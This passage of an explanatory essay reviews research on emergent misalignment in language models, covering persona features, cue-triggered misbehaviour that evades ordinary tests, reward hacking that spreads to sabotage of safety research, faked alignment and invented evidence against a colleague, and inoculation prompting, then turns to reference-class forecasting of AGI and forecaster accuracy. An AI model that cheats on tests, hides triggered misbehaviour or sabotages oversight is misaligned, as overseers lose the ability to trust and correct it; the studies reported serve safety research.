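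Later work traced such patterns to ordinary text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights. Strengthening a single pattern caused up to 62% of answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern of this kind before any harmful training, so that training can't have created it.

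Evolution and breeding don't predict this result very well. Breeding for one trait can bring others along because one gene may affect several parts of the body, whereas bad car advice and bank robbery go together because the same sort of person does both in stories. Upbringing fits a little better, since a child who cheats may come to think of herself as a cheat, though few children change so much after a few thousand bad examples. The idea that training selects a character from human writing explains the result best. For a language model, that writing partly takes the place of a child's inborn drives, and it includes many villains.

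### Models that misbehave only on cue

The damage looked easy to repair at first. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. They tested for misalignment with general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.

Dubiński and colleagues then asked questions that resembled the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the instructions asked for each answer in the form of a piece of Python code, the rates were much higher:

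| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 31% |
| 90% | 25% | 43% |

In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code didn't remove the misaligned answers when the question contained a cue related to code.

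This is the closest current evidence to the tiger cub analogy, because a model can pass every ordinary test and still behave badly later. But a cue triggers the model's bad behaviour, rather than greater age or strength. Unlike a tiger's keeper, developers can test for such cues by asking models questions that resemble doubtful parts of the training data.

### When cheating spreads, and when it doesn't

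Developers don't usually train models on poisoned recipes, but they do reward cheating by accident. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's real training also behaved worse in other ways. Some cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with four public models and found a weaker effect. The models readily learned to cheat, even when their instructions described the tricks and asked them not to use them, but other bad behaviour followed only sometimes. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by inventing evidence that a human colleague broke the rules. One small model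 did this 65% of the time after learning about the tricks from documents, but across all the tests it misbehaved about 13% of the time on average. The largest model's behaviour barely changed when it learned of the tricks from its instructions.

OpenAI's results were also mixed. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real programming tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports another negative result in its title. So cheating in training can lead to other bad behaviour, but how often it does depends on the model, the tasks and the test.

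The same forum report lists three remedies that worked for Anthropic: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last remedy, known as inoculation prompting, is counterintuitive. It makes sense if the model is learning what kind of character it is. A child who bluffs in a card game doesn't learn to be a liar, because everyone has agreed that bluffing is part of the game. Breeding has no equivalent, because dogs selected for biting will have offspring that bite, even if the breeder tells them that biting is acceptable.

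In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how far the comparison with a child goes. They gave Llama 3.3 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. When a note in its instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. This supports Anthropic's finding, although Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from such notes.

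Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the lesson before the programming tasks, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed convinced and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models.

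Parents rely on children to apply a lesson in situations where nobody repeats it, but this model failed to do so even though it could recite the lesson. Jose and Stastny think the documents were too weak to break the model's link between cheating and bad character, which it had learned from far more text. When they used documents to create a new link, between cheating and a particular style of moral reasoning, the effects of later training did follow that link. They tested only one model, and a developer with more documents might succeed.

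Inoculation prompting can also leave a model with cues that set off misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions worded like the original note could do this even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, but it didn't disappear. The analogy with a child fails here, because a child who has learned that bluffing is allowed at cards doesn't start lying when told that it isn't.

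## Past cases as forecasts: how accurate they have been

People need a reference class with many cases to work out a frequency, so they can't get one from a single case such as human evolution. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. If 14 of his last 20 kitchens took more than eight weeks, there is roughly a 70% chance that this one will too, however good his plan sounds.

The forecast depends on which cases the reference class includes. If eight of the 20 kitchens were in old houses and seven of those took more than eight weeks, the owner of an old house could put the chance of taking that long at 88%. Those eight cases are more like the owner's own, but with so few, one different result would change the figure by more than 12 percentage points.

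### Counting the years without AGI

The chance that AGI will arrive in a given year can't be estimated from past frequency alone. Nobody has built AGI, so that frequency is zero, as it was for every invention before somebody made it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this kind of problem. His example was someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants to know the chance that it will rise tomorrow.

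The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of k failures in a row is 1/(k + 1). After n failures, the chance that the next m trials also fail is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and the chance of at least one success is

m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, n is 70, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

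But progress may depend more on compute than on time. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute behind the largest AI systems has grown tenfold 20 times since 1956 and will do so four more times in the next ten years. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 4/25, or 16%, for those ten years. Both figures come from the same history, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found a more serious fault in Laplace's rule. The rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so someone applying it in 1956 with one-year trials would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year chance falls to 83% with two-year trials and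 rises to 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson's solution is to choose the chance of success on the first trial from what people know about similar projects. If that chance is 1/N, the simplest version of his method replaces Laplace's formula with m/(n + m + N − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table applies the formula to the next ten years, after 70 years of failure:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
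|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% |

Davidson preferred 1/300, and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. He based this on four reference classes, including technologies that transformed work and society, and ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. His 11 examples of the latter took a median of 75 years. He called all these arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could choose a figure at least three times higher or lower.

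The estimate also depended heavily on what he counted as a trial. With his preferred starting chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted compute. The last two were higher because research effort and compute were growing quickly, so he expected many more trials before 2036. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

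An optimistic starting assumption about AGI can lead to a very pessimistic forecast if the forecaster also allows for the possibility that AGI can't be built. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum discussion of Davidson's work, gives the example of a person who starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and otherwise trusts Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that 64 years of failure are strong evidence that AGI can't be built. By 2020, this person should be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and should give it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036.

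Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. This person would not know what AI systems could do. In 2021, Davidson thought that taking those capabilities into account made AGI in the next few years less likely, because the best systems were still far from it. Since then, systems have progressed from doing software tasks that take a skilled person minutes to doing ones that take hours. His 8% is still a reasonable starting point, but using it as an overall forecast in 2026 would be a mistake.

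### A direct test of forecasting by analogy

Most people who forecast from past cases think of one or two similar events and expect the same result. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether a fixed procedure would help. Experts listed past situations that resembled the one they had to predict, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these lists.

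For example, an expert predicting how a pay dispute would end might list three earlier disputes. If the two most similar ended in a strike, the administrator would forecast a strike, even if the expert felt this one would end differently.

The experts predicted the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Those who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from the procedure were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other experts did not help.

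This is good evidence that listing several cases and comparing them beats an expert's unaided guess. The 60% figure is harder to interpret, because experts with direct experience of a similar conflict may have known more about the new one anyway. With only eight conflicts, a few unusual ones could also have changed the percentages a good deal.

The advantage may not carry over to forecasts about AGI. The experts in the study chose among a few possible outcomes of a familiar kind of event, and some had lived through something very similar. Nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, and people disagree about what the possible outcomes are. The procedure should work better for narrower questions about AI, such as whether a legislature will pass a safety bill after an accident, because there are many earlier accidents and bills to compare it with.

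### How people and GPT-4 misapply analogies

The procedure also needs someone who can think of the right cases and reject the wrong ones. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) tested both skills in 199 business students and 60 runs of the GPT-4 version available in September 2024.

Everyone read two stories. In the first, a doctor treats a tumour by aiming several weak beams of radiation at it from different angles, which spares the healthy tissue around it. In the second, dolphins push shipwrecked sailors in all directions, but only those pushed towards land return to describe it, so sailors believe that dolphins push people to safety.

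Each participant then tried to solve one of two business problems. In one, a factory needed more supplies than either the roads or the railway could carry, so it could split the load between several routes, as the doctor had done with the beams. In the other, employees who finished a voluntary training course became 23% more productive on average, but productivity fell by 8% when the company made everyone take it. The 23% figure left out the people who had found the course useless and dropped out of the trial, who correspond to the sailors who never came home.

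After a first attempt, the researchers told participants that one of the stories could help. GPT-4 then claimed to have used the right story in all 30 runs, but also the wrong one in 29. The students were more selective, claiming the right story in 30 of 92 cases and the wrong one in 12, but most missed the useful analogy even after the hint.

Puranam and colleagues found that GPT-4's false matches came mostly from surface features, such as the dolphins being in the sea and the factory being on the coast. Students more often misunderstood how the causes in a story fitted together. But GPT-4 was much better than the students at solving the problems, so citing an irrelevant story didn't stop it from finding the answer. The hint may have led it to mention every story it had, and newer models may be more selective.

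The results suggest using a language model to find possible precedents and having people check each one. The students weren't very good at checking either, since more than a quarter of the stories they claimed after the hint were wrong. Bartha's requirement that an arguer state how the known similarities connect to the conclusion would help, because a similarity such as "both involve the sea" is not a reason to split up deliveries.

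### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the "outside view"

Some people think forecasters should rely on past cases even when the event has no close precedent. Robin Hanson did this in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008. Economic growth had sped up greatly after people took up farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and Hanson treated AI as a possible next change of the same kind. Yudkowsky reasoned from a causal model instead. He argued that an AI that could improve its own design would become better at making further improvements, and that neither farming nor industry had worked that way.

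According to an edit in Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Yudkowsky also pointed out that people sometimes call an analogy a reference class when it isn't one. A real reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarities.

That objection applies to Hanson's growth history, which has only two earlier changes to count. Those two cases show that growth can speed up enormously, but they give almost no information about how often such changes happen or how large the next one will be. A causal model, however, may depend on several steps that nobody has measured, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the forecast. Past cases provide some check on whether the predicted speed is unusual, which is a reason to use both methods.

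Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, criticised the phrase "outside view". It originally meant ignoring the details of a project and looking at the statistics of similar ones, as with the builder's kitchens. Tests of forecasting had given this method a good reputation. Kokotajlo found that people had begun using the phrase for many other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He had heard some people call one of Ajeya Cotra's forecasting models an outside view and others call it an inside view.

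He complained that the good reputation of reference classes had spread to methods that hadn't earned it. He also thought it was backwards to claim that people must use the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen it arrive, since the method works best when there are many past cases.

A reviewer of the essay thought the distinction was still useful and said Kokotajlo should have asked people to be more specific rather than telling them to drop the phrase. Another reader used "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's advice sensible but stood by his own. The reviewer's milder advice is enough to solve the problem Kokotajlo identified, because when someone says AGI is unlikely "on the outside view", a listener can ask which cases, if any, they counted.

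### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last major update 2020) tried to build a reference class for judging whether AI might improve very suddenly. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the speed of transatlantic messages and the length of bridges.

It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's output had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600. If a new design raised it to 800 five years later, the gain would equal 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

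Ten events clearly put at least one measure more than a century ahead of its previous trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead in message speed. The researchers found no jump of even ten years in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. They also found none in 2012 from AlexNet, a neural network that famously improved image recognition, although they had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

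A forecaster could use at least three figures from this survey to estimate the chance of a similar jump in AI. Clear jumps of more than a century occurred in 32% of the trends but made up only 1.4% of new data points. They occurred at a rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or about 1% per decade. This rate is low partly because some trends cover thousands of years with poor records. All three figures describe the same events, so which one to use depends on whether the question is about a whole technology, its next improvement or the next ten years.

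Whether a trend contains a jump also depends on the curve fitted to it. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped repeatedly relative to a linear or exponential trend, but a steeper curve fits the same data with no jump of more than ten years' progress. AI Impacts also chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it describes its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The survey shows that sudden progress is possible but fairly unusual. It doesn't show whether AI has whatever made nuclear weapons an exception.

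### What forecasting panels got wrong

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their predictions with the results on the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

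Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

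The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured far less than either group had predicted. So the participants didn't underestimate new technology in general.

The institute's later panel, which it surveys regularly, has made similar mistakes about AI. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that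 earlier models had solved three between them. The 2026 forecast was still too low, but the gap of 19 percentage points amounts to only about three problems.

In spring 2026, the panel predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter measure than the 50% version. The longest horizon at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

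### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A different group did better on tests of AI ability. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

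| Measure | Value at the start | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
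| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because the test was faulty. In an audit released in February 2026, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which would have made a score of 88% hard to reach legitimately.

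Of the forecasts that were too low, the revenue forecast was furthest off. Its starting figure was out of date, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also relied on precedent, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. On Cybench, by contrast, Epoch AI thinks the error arose partly because some people ignored the trend in scores and reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed.

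### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI 2027, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in most of its measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment published by the AI Futures Project, concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

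The 65% is an average over categories such as revenue and compute. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, which the forecasters considered less important. They also found an error in a graph of METR's time horizons that they had published with the scenario. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model had implied.

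The forecasters had an obvious interest in a good grade, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. The scenario's match with events in 2026 has also been mixed. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in yearly revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation that year. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had passed a rate of $65 billion a year. In September, it relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

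Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists some mistakes. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that an AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which did not appear.

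### Did the errors run one way?

Forecasts of AI test scores were usually too low, especially those from panels that didn't already expect very fast progress. Forecasts of how AI would affect the world have been wrong in both directions. Revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, while public concern and AI's contribution to AI research grew more slowly than some forecasters predicted.

Even the consistent errors on test scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because they aren't independent. Forecasts on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were all too low, but all four questions depended on progress in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated that progress would get every one wrong.

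Reliance on precedent explains only some of the errors. Superforecasters, whose methods rely heavily on past frequencies, underestimated AI progress more than experts did, which fits the idea that relying on precedent made their forecasts worse. But in the 2022 tournament, a simple program that extended existing trends did at least as well as individual forecasters across all 38 questions. A program that assumed no change also did this well, mainly because many questions were about rare events or slow trends, but it would have failed badly at predicting AI test scores. The useful precedent for a test score was its recent growth, and forecasters who relied on the general difficulty of the task did worse.

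Predictions of when AGI will arrive still differ widely. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then slightly earlier in 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 and its superforecasters 2047, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists.

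Part of this gap comes from the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.
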